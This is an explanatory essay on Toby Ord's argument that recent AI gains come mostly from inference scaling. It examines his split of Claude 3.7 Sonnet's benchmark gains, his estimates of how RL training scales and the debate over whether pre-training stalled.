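# Toby Ord's argument that recent AI gains come mostly from inference scaling

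## Training compute, inference compute and why the difference matters

Inference scaling means improving an AI model's answers by using more computation each time someone uses it, rather than using more to train it. From late 2024 it became one of the main ways developers raised the scores of large language models on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Developers also changed how they trained those models during the same months, so higher scores could come from either source. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay published on his website on 3 October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two and concluded that most of the gains came from inference scaling.

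Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University, best known for *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. In his essays on scaling, he uses charts that developers and evaluators have published, rather than inside data, and works out what the axes imply.

The October essay is part of a series by Ord. *The Scaling Paradox*, published on 13 January 2025, argued that AI scaling laws describe steeply diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* followed a week later and explained how to read charts of inference scaling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published on 12 February, discussed how the shift to inference scaling affects regulation. In May Ord modelled how AI agents fail on long tasks. On 19 September, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he worked out how little information reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model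 per hour. *How Well Does RL Scale?* appeared seventeen days after the October essay and examines whether more RL training can keep improving models. The same month he returned to regulation in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and on 22 December he published *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Ord did not post most of the series, including the October essay, on the Effective Altruism Forum until 2 February 2026.

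### Three places to spend compute

Compute is simply the amount of calculation a computer does. The developer of a language model can add more of it at three points.

Pre-training is the first stage of training and has usually been the largest. The model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which has some knowledge of nearly every subject people write about. Ord uses the term "base model" a little more loosely. In his comparison, it means whichever model the developer trained further to make the new one, and in the case he measures, that was already a finished commercial chatbot.

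Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pre-training. The developer sets problems whose answers a machine can check, such as a mathematics question with a known solution or a program that has to pass certain tests. The model writes out its working and gives an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to work that way in future. The written working is called the chain of thought, and a model trained by RL to produce a long one before answering is called a reasoning model. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas RL training may give a single verdict, right or wrong, only after many thousands of tokens. The first version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, and the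 May 2025 version wrote about 23,000.

Inference is the third place: running the finished model to answer somebody's question. The model does a full round of calculation for each token it writes, so an answer thirty times as long costs something like thirty times as much. This is why researchers outside the companies, who cannot see the computers, count tokens instead. (RL training involves a great deal of inference too, since the model has to write all those practice answers. When Ord contrasts training with inference, he means the inference that happens after release.)

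In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared a language model to an employee. Pre-training is like paying for the person's schooling, through university and perhaps a doctorate. Inference scaling is like giving the same person 100 or 1,000 minutes instead of ten to write a report for a client, with time for a second draft. Both improve the report. Unlike an employee, though, a language model does not automatically make use of the extra time. Ord said in the same interview that if the chain of thought is made ten times longer, the model loses track of its reasoning unless the developer has put a lot of effort into RL training to keep it coherent.

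Until about 2024, most of the added compute went into pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, reportedly disappointed OpenAI, and was soon set to be retired. Ord takes this as the end of the era of scaling pre-training, though he told 80,000 Hours that the point is "somewhat disputed". The argument in his October essay doesn't really depend on it. Whether or not more pre-training would still bring gains, a reasoning model differs from its base model in both its RL training and the number of tokens it writes, and one can ask how much each contributes.

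### Reading a logarithmic axis

Most of the evidence comes from charts that plot a benchmark score against compute, tokens or cost. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent multiplication by the same factor. For example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are evenly spaced.

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent when it writes 1,000 tokens per question, 60 per cent at 10,000 and 80 per cent at 100,000. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, these points form a straight line that looks like steady progress, although the first 20-point gain took 9,000 extra tokens and the second took 90,000. Each 20-point gain on this line multiplies the token count by ten, and each ten-point gain multiplies it by a little over three. A line with a different slope would have different multipliers. On an ordinary axis with one centimetre per thousand tokens, the three points would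 fall at one centimetre, ten centimetres and one metre.

People who know the Moore's law chart tend to misread charts that plot scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. The Moore's law chart has its logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, so fifty years of exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip appear as a straight line and look modest. Ord points out that a logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis does the opposite. It makes progress look more impressive than it is, because each equal gain in score along a straight line requires multiplying the compute. The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Over a wide enough range the points form an S-curve, and the straight stretch is its middle.

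A straight line of this kind is not impressive in itself, because brute force can produce a similar one. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The results also look fairly straight between success rates of about 20 and 80 per cent. Ord guesses that o1 does better than such brute force, but he could not show it from OpenAI's chart, which had no numbers on its horizontal axis.

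The same essay gives a good example of how much these axes can hide. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored as high as 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, up from o1's 32 per cent three months earlier. But the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the cheapest o1 run, and the more expensive one used more than a thousand times as much, at around $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on puzzles of this type. Nobody had published results for the two models at the same budget, so outsiders could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more inference compute.

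Telling whether a model has improved or is just using more inference compute requires each model's full curve of score against tokens, with some overlap in the token ranges. If the newer model scores higher with the same number of tokens, or equally well with fewer, the model itself has become better. If its result lies further to the right on much the same curve, the gain comes from using more tokens. The October essay applies this reading to a reasoning model and its base model.

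### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it. The developer pays for inference again with every answer. If training costs *T*, each answer costs *c* to produce, and the model gives *n* answers in its lifetime, then the average cost of an answer is

*T*/*n* + *c*.

More customers shrink the first term. They do nothing to the second.

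Ord illustrates the difference with the first reasoning models. The RL training was so small next to pre-training that it raised the total cost of training to something like 1.01 times what it had been. The best benchmark results, though, needed answers around 30 times as long. To see what this does, take some invented round numbers. Training costs $100 million, an answer costs one cent, and the model gives ten billion answers. Training then comes to one cent per answer and inference to another cent, two cents in all. Now add the RL training and the long answers:

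| | Training, per answer | Inference, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 cent | 1 cent | 2.00 cents |
| After, same number of answers | 1.01 cents | 30 cents | 31.01 cents |
| After, twice as many answers | 0.505 cents | 30 cents | 30.505 cents |

Doubling the business saves half a cent, which is what Ord means when he writes that inference costs "can't be made up in volume". Traditional software follows the pattern in the first column, with high upfront spending and copies that cost almost nothing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that AI might become more like selling hammers, where the seller has to make each one.

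The figure of 1.01 is rough and probably at the low end. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it assumed that training the early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute of their base models. Using 1.3 instead of 1.01 would raise the total in the middle row only from 31.01 cents to 31.3, so the illustration would still hold. However, it describes only the first generation of reasoning models, because developers soon put far more compute into RL training.

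Ord also supposes that the big developers were already starting to spend more compute on serving their models than on training them. The evidence for this is more mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the company's 2025 split at roughly even. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, but calls those estimates somewhat speculative. Most of the research and training money goes on experiments, however, and Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, was a small share of it at all three companies examined. Serving may well cost more than that run alone. In any case, Ord's argument requires only that inference spending already be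 large enough for a thirtyfold increase to be a serious expense, and thirty times OpenAI's 2024 inference spending would be $54 billion.

No company would face quite that increase, because none generates long answers to every question. Ord notes that a developer can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple request, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every request. More pre-training usually goes with a larger model, so the costs of pre-training are not purely one-off. RL training does not change the model's size, so the distinction between one-time and recurring costs is clearest in Ord's comparison of RL training with longer answers.

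By Ord's measurement, longer answers account for 63 to 92 per cent of the gain, depending on the benchmark. Later that October, he concluded from results like this that inference scaling gives a model more time on a problem without making it more intelligent. He added that RL training is close to the limit of what anyone can afford, so developers may no longer have any way to turn compute into intelligence.

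Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord published on 16 February 2026, agrees that RL training helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that the cost of those outputs does not shrink as the number of users grows. It disputes how long the burden lasts, because the price of reaching any given level of ability has been falling fast, and it finds the evidence on the limits of RL training thin. It also notes that harder tasks often need more steps whoever does them, so a longer answer may be a sign that the model can now do something it could not do before at any length.

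The disagreement is about whether the added compute makes a model better at a given level of inference compute, or lets a largely unchanged model use more inference compute on each task. RL training makes the two harder to separate, because it also teaches the model to make use of the extra inference compute.

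## How Ord split the gains, and whether the split holds

Ord's October essay reworks an estimate from *Quantifying the Algorithmic Improvement from Reasoning Models*, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published in August 2025. Ho and Berg compared two Anthropic models, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. According to *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), from the newsletter Interconnects, the newer model was the first that Anthropic had explicitly trained to use more tokens at inference. Users can turn its "extended thinking" on or off without changing the weights, so the pair seems to offer a clean way to separate the effect of RL training from the effect of longer answers. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to each.

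### The even split

Ho and Berg measured progress as a "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. They fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the older model's compute. For OpenAI's o1 against GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. For the Claude pair, the estimates ran from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

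Ord attributed Claude's improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off to RL training, and the further improvement from turning thinking on to longer answers. The two effects were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means that each contributed a little over threefold.

Ho and Berg point out a flaw in this themselves. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning thinking on multiplied the count by another 10 to 20. The half they credited to RL training therefore includes some inference scaling. Other models have the same problem. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained models whose thinking can be turned on and off, and found that reasoning still appeared in answers that should have had none, even with a training recipe designed to prevent it.

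### Ord's reading of the same data

Ord splits the gains by token count rather than by whether thinking is on or off. He plots benchmark scores against the number of tokens per answer, on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI had run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and with different thinking budgets, and the points from those runs lie close to a straight line. The single point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies a little below that line. Ord calls the vertical gap between this point and the line the RL boost, meaning the improvement 3.7 would show if it wrote no more than 3.5 did. He attributes the rest of the improvement to inference scaling.

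On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems for high-school pupils, the line passes 6 percentage points above the older model. It then rises another 28 points to the newer model's longest answers, which use about 30 times as many tokens. Those 28 points are 82 per cent of the total 34-point gain.

These figures also explain most of the disagreement with Ho and Berg. A rise of 28 points over a thirtyfold increase is about 19 points for each tenfold increase, or nearly 6 for each doubling. With thinking off and two to three times the tokens, 3.7 should then score about 12 to 15 points above 3.5. Someone who credited all of that to RL training would give it 35 to 44 per cent of the gain, which is not far from half. Ord moves 6 to 9 of those points into the other column. (The comparison is loose, because Ho and Berg count in multiples of compute and Ord counts in points.)

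He repeated the exercise on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME:

| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference scaling (points) | Total | Share from inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

The 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond required more than ten times as many tokens. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of his next essay, Ord observes that the mock AIME score rises from 20 to 80 per cent as tokens increase a hundredfold. On that logarithmic trend, a 45-point gain again requires about 30 times as many tokens.

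The 92 per cent share for inference scaling is probably too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near the bottom of the scale on the mock AIME, where the S-curve flattens out. A straight line passes too low there and makes the RL boost look smaller than it is. Ord notes this problem and also tried S-shaped curves, but the RL boost remained substantially smaller than the gain from inference scaling whichever curve he fitted.

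Ord doesn't discuss a related weakness. The newer model's answers are longer even with thinking off, so it has not been measured at the older model's length. On all three benchmarks, he has to extend the line a little beyond the data to estimate the RL boost. With a gap of 4 or 6 points, a slight bend in the line would change the percentages noticeably. It would take a large bend to reverse the ranking on MATH or the mock AIME, but a smaller one could reverse it on GPQA Diamond.

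### One pair of models

All three results come from the same two models, and Ord has to assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg, who made the assumption first, describe it as reading tea leaves. Their main evidence is that Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. In his later paper, Ord writes only that 3.7 Sonnet was "likely derived" from 3.5 Sonnet.

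Ord argues that a mistake here would strengthen his conclusion. If Anthropic had improved the base model in some other way before the RL training began, and this accounted for 3 of the 6 points on MATH, the RL boost would be 3 points, the total 31, and the share from inference scaling 90 per cent. He is right about that case, but the comparison could also understate the RL boost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product, and Anthropic may already have given it some RL training on problems with checkable answers, which the comparison would leave out. An improved base model might also be better at using long answers, in which case the slope of the line would be partly due to pre-training.

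One forum commenter objected more generally that public comparisons can't separate the causes, because the base model, the later training and the test settings may all have changed between any two released models. The commenter wanted comparisons at fixed budgets and controlled experiments across several generations before drawing broad conclusions. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study of nine models, makes a similar point that, for tasks outside mathematics and science, separating the effects requires access to the models before and after each stage of training. Ord largely agrees. He says that people inside the companies could easily do the analysis properly, and that looking at other companies' models is an obvious next step. Those models might well give different numbers, since the Microsoft study found that DeepSeek's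 R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other on the 2025 AIME, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

The essay's title is also broader than its data. "Recent AI gains" would include progress from one base model to the next, but Ord's method holds the base model fixed and measures a single step, from one chatbot to one early reasoning model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the gains from longer answers levelled off in every release period, and that models trained with more compute scored higher whatever the amount of inference. Ord's charts don't show this progress from more training compute. Measuring it requires comparing model generations at matched token budgets, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute recommend in *How Inference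 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

His three benchmarks are also ones on which reasoning models do especially well. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and very little on tests of creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ord's split doesn't explain what has improved AI models at those tasks.

### What would the base model do with thirty times the tokens?

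Even with perfect data, Ord's split could depend on the order in which he measures the two effects. He first measures the effect of RL training with answers kept at the base model's short length, then measures the effect of lengthening them. Lengthening the base model's answers first and then adding RL training could give a different split, because RL training is what taught the model to make use of long answers.

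Call the base model's own gain from thirty times the tokens *u*. On MATH level 5 the full gain is 34 points, so RL training measured at the long length is worth 34 − *u*:

| Base model's gain from 30 times the tokens (*u*) | RL training's credit at the short length | RL training's credit at the long length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6 | 34 |
| 14 points | 6 | 20 |
| 28 points | 6 | 6 |

If the base model would have gained 28 points from longer output without RL training, the order makes no difference and Ord's split is correct. If it would have gained nothing, RL training gets either 18 per cent of the credit or all of it, depending on the order, and averaging the two orders would give it 20 of the 34 points. We can't tell from Ord's data how much the base model would have gained, because they include only one result for it, at its ordinary length.

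Ord's argument about costs doesn't depend on *u*. However useful the training was, a customer who has the reasoning model but pays only for short answers gets 6 of the 34 points, and has to pay for longer answers every time to get the other 28. Ord writes in the body of the essay that the gains come from the inference scaling that RL training "opens up", which fits this reading well. The stronger claim, that RL training itself contributed little, does depend on *u*.

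### Experiments with base models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on *u*, though none repeats Ord's comparison exactly. Most give a model many attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt is right. This lets an ordinary model use more tokens, but it assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) comes closest. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its base model V3, giving both sides of each pair the same total number of tokens. On MATH-500, a broader selection of competition problems, many short attempts did about as well as long reasoning. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. The harder problems might really need long reasoning, or the older ones might have leaked into the training data.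 The paper favours neither explanation, but notes that people found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, which hints at leakage. On puzzles with adjustable difficulty, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy versions and fell behind on medium ones, and both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest.

However, neither pair includes a base model unaffected by RL training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has already had that training even with thinking off, and Ho and Berg mention that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. Both comparisons probably make the side without long reasoning look better than an unaffected base model would.

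Balachandran and colleagues tested the same October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord uses, along with GPT-4o and two other conventional models. They gave each model five attempts and a perfect checker, then compared the weakest result with the best reasoning model's average score. On GPQA Diamond the gap was 3.5 points. This is weak evidence for a large *u*, because the questions have four options and random guessing would get 76 per cent of them right at least once in five tries, about the same as the best reasoning models' averages of 76 to 78 per cent. On the AIME, where guessing is much harder, a large gap remained.

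They also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts. On easy instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, its score rose from 42 to 95 per cent and nearly matched o1's. On hard instances, the extra attempts made no significant difference. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-4o's score rose steadily each time they multiplied the number of attempts, so *u* is certainly not zero on that test if a perfect checker is available. These results don't show what a base model could do with one long answer, because the experiment limited the conventional models to 4,096 tokens per attempt.

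With enough attempts, base models can overtake their RL-trained versions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models write solutions the base model can already produce, and that the range of solvable problems often narrows during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats this narrowing as a fault in current training methods, which can destroy abilities the base model had. On this view, RL training mostly makes good solutions more frequent.

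But *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that allowing very large numbers of attempts rewards luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 63 per cent of them right at least once in 1,000 tries. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of the attempts is right, and the scores of models that rely on guessing drop quickly under that rule. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says it is still unresolved whether RL training teaches new reasoning.

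*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports another experiment, which steered base models towards particular reasoning behaviours at suitable moments, without giving them repeated attempts. On three sets of mathematics problems, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base models and models trained purely by RL. The paper concludes that such training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. This suggests that RL training adds few new skills, but a model needs to know when to use its skills in order to benefit from a long answer, and the base models did not manage this unaided.

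The best evidence for a large *u* is Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Their method needs no training or checker, and returns a single answer. It takes the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer and raises it to a power, which favours the more probable answers. With a power of four, an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Calculating this exactly for every possible answer is infeasible, so the algorithm drafts one, repeatedly rewrites parts of it, and tends to keep the more probable versions. The rewriting uses extra inference compute. Karan and Du report that base models sampled this way match and sometimes beat an RL-trained model.

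A later test was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the same sampler, with a power of four, on other small models. On MATH-500, the RL-trained versions stayed about 8 to 12 points ahead. On the 2025 AIME, one base model scored 13.75 per cent with the sampler, up from 9.58 per cent with ordinary sampling. But it scored 13.33 per cent when it took the most probable token at every step, which needs no extra compute. The experiment capped the length of answers, so a higher cap might have helped. The researchers also let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL-trained model's choice of token at a small fraction of positions. This beat the sampler by about as much as the RL-trained model did.

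Ord's split gives RL training its smallest share on AIME problems, 4 points out of 49. Base models also stayed clearly behind on these problems, both with this sampler and with Balachandran and colleagues' five attempts. If RL training's contribution were measured at the long length, it would probably be a good deal more than 4 points.

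## Whether further training can keep making models better

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early reasoning model, built when developers still spent little on RL training compared with pre-training. The small RL boost in that one case doesn't show whether a hundred times as much RL training would bring a large one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Ord that RL training makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argued that the jump in answer length was a one-off and that further gains would come from more RL training. Ord responded with *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in which he grants that more RL training keeps raising scores and calculates how much compute each increase takes.

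### From OpenAI's chart to a factor of 10,000

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one plotted against the compute used for RL training and the other against the compute used for answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. OpenAI left off the numbers, but Ord reads each axis as covering almost exactly a hundredfold increase.

A hundredfold increase in inference raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL training raises it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the gain from RL training as half the gain from inference, so going from 20 to 80 per cent should take four tenfold increases in RL training instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. (Without the rounding, it would take about 4,300 times as much.) By the same rule, ten times the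 RL training raises the score about as much as using three times the tokens, since three is roughly the square root of ten.

Ord checks this rule against later models. In a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL training raised the score on another version of the AIME from about 26 to 88 per cent, which fits the rule well. OpenAI's charts of score against tokens also show that o3, which had about ten times as much RL training as o1, does as well as o1 would with three times the tokens.

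In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. This comparison is weaker evidence because Ord does not know how much RL training GPT-5 had. He says the result would fit another tenfold increase in RL training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether there was one.

So Hendrycks was partly right. Needing a third of the tokens for the same score is a real improvement at a fixed length, and it compounds with each tenfold increase in RL training. Ord objects to how much compute the next few increases would take.

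### A millionfold increase for one GPT generation

Ord compares RL training with pre-training by relating each to inference. He cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference, or three tenfold increases. RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching the gain from a GPT generation would take six, or 1,000,000 times the RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess.

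RL training was nevertheless a bargain at first, because it started from almost nothing. Take the compute used for pre-training as 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Under Ord's rule, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, but the first adds about 9 per cent to the cost of training, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that RL training had already reached the middle row of the table. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably close.

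Ord estimates that developers had by then increased RL compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his own rule, that gave them roughly a GPT generation's worth of progress for very little money. The next millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that for such an increase it would have to replace each chip with five new data centres, each as large as the one it used for Grok 4, and use five years of the world's electricity production.

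Epoch AI had reached a similar view of the near term. In an article on why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, it wrote that tripling RL and other post-training would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget, so growth at that rate probably couldn't last much more than a year. But it expected total training compute to start growing again afterwards, and GPT-6 to need much more than GPT-5.

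Ord ended more pessimistically, suggesting that more compute may no longer make models more intelligent. A commenter replied that the next three tenfold increases in RL training should bring at least as much benefit as the last three, largely by making longer chains of thought useful. Ord's rule implies much the same, provided someone pays for the longer chains. In the discussion, he conceded that his closing line came across "a bit stronger than I intended". His main claim is that compute scaling will drive AI progress less than it used to, which he considers a reason to expect longer timelines to very capable AI.

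### How far the slope could move

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objects that Ord is reading slopes from a handful of points on a chart with no axis numbers, and that outsiders can't see details that often change such trends. It also expects the slope to improve as training methods do. In experiments it cites, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method. This suggests that the slope depends heavily on the method, but the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show what OpenAI could achieve.

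A change in the slope matters a great deal here because it alters an exponent. Let *s* be the number of tenfold increases in inference that one tenfold increase in RL training is worth. A gain the size of a GPT generation then needs 10^(3/*s*) times the RL compute:

- With Ord's *s* of 0.5, it needs 1,000,000 times.
- With the unrounded 0.55 from the o1 chart, it needs about 285,000 times.
- If better methods doubled the slope, making *s* equal to 1, it would need 1,000 times.

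A thousandfold increase in RL compute would still be very expensive for a developer whose RL training already uses as much compute as its pre-training, but it would not require several years of the world's electricity. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI had little reason to make RL training efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, and that developers have since put much of their effort into using RL beyond mathematics and programming. The AIME charts don't measure gains in those areas.

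Ord's conversion from training to inference also assumes that an older model could reach the new score if someone spent enough on its answers. A July note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, gives some reason to doubt this, because new models typically make the most difference at high spending and reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. No amount of extra inference can replace the extra training on such tasks, so Ord's conversion applies only to tasks that the older model can already do some of the time.

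### Longer answers than the model saw in training

If RL training can't be scaled much further, Ord expects inference scaling to be the main form of compute scaling left. How far it can go depends partly on how models perform when they write longer answers than they did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes two possibilities. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during RL training might improve with longer answers only up to that length, which is how Tillman thinks o1 and R1 behaved. Alternatively, it might keep improving at a million tokens or a billion. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and believes that developers started to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

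Tillman sets the boundary at a level of compute, *N*, such that 99 per cent of the training compute went on tasks using no more than *N* each, so that a single enormous training problem doesn't count as practice at that length. Extrapolation beyond *N* has a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which scores stop rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond *N* divided by the gain that the curve below *N* would predict. If the curve predicts a rise from 60 to 80 per cent and the model reaches 70, the slope is 0.5.

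If a model stops improving at *N*, inference scaling depends on continued RL training. The model would have to practise on longer tasks to make longer answers useful, and each attempt would cost more. If Ord is right about the limits of RL training, inference scaling would then slow down too. A model that extrapolates well could keep improving on hard problems without more training, though the user would pay for the longer answer each time. Tillman expects this to speed up the most impressive achievements of AI. Even if Ord is right that the model is only getting more time to think, progress at the frontier could still be fast.

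Outsiders generally can't measure any of this because they don't know *N*. Developers don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

### Had pre-training stalled?

RL training would matter less to Ord's forecast if developers could go back to relying on pre-training. When readers challenged his premise that the era of scaling pre-training was ending, Ord said he expects the scaling laws, which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, to hold. But he thinks developers have gone from increasing pre-training compute more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and that the practical value of each tenfold increase has also declined.

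A model can get better at predicting text without becoming much more useful. Ord imagines one trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. More rhymes would keep improving its predictions but not its abilities in the world. GPT-4 and its successors have already been trained on most books, so he thinks adding more Reddit comments doesn't help them much. He estimates that pre-training now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, though he says this may be temporary.

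In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov also expects compute scaling to slow, but later. Funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and natural text will run out at around the same time. After that, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. Nesov and others also argue that GPT-4.5, at ten times the compute of GPT-4, was too small a step to show that pre-training gains had stalled. The computers for another hundredfold step won't be ready until 2028 to 2030.

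Hardware may also explain why OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 so quickly. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that the ideal model for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard of 2024, would have about 7 trillion parameters. Running such a model, or giving it RL training with long chains of thought, became practical only with Nvidia's next generation of server racks.

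Ord replied that if companies can't afford to serve very large models, that helps explain the stall rather than counting against it. He also asked why OpenAI had never turned GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model if it was as good as its defenders said. One defender pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. Ord answered that benchmarks go in and out of use, and that people were far more excited when GPT-4 was released. He agreed that the evidence was subjective.

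In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) finally provided some data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which published OpenAI's own measurements of how well its base models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better.

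In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these measurements. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

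The first of these lines supports Ord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a striking example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. (That gap includes both RL training and longer answers, so it doesn't help to divide the credit between them.)

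The second line suggests that the stall, at least at OpenAI, was temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, the stall was a failure of execution rather than a sign that pre-training had stopped improving models. The chart alone can't settle this because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like the same data plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of bigger training runs from those of better methods. Ord's claim concerns only what companies gain by adding more chips, and he says he doesn't dispute progress from better pre-training methods.

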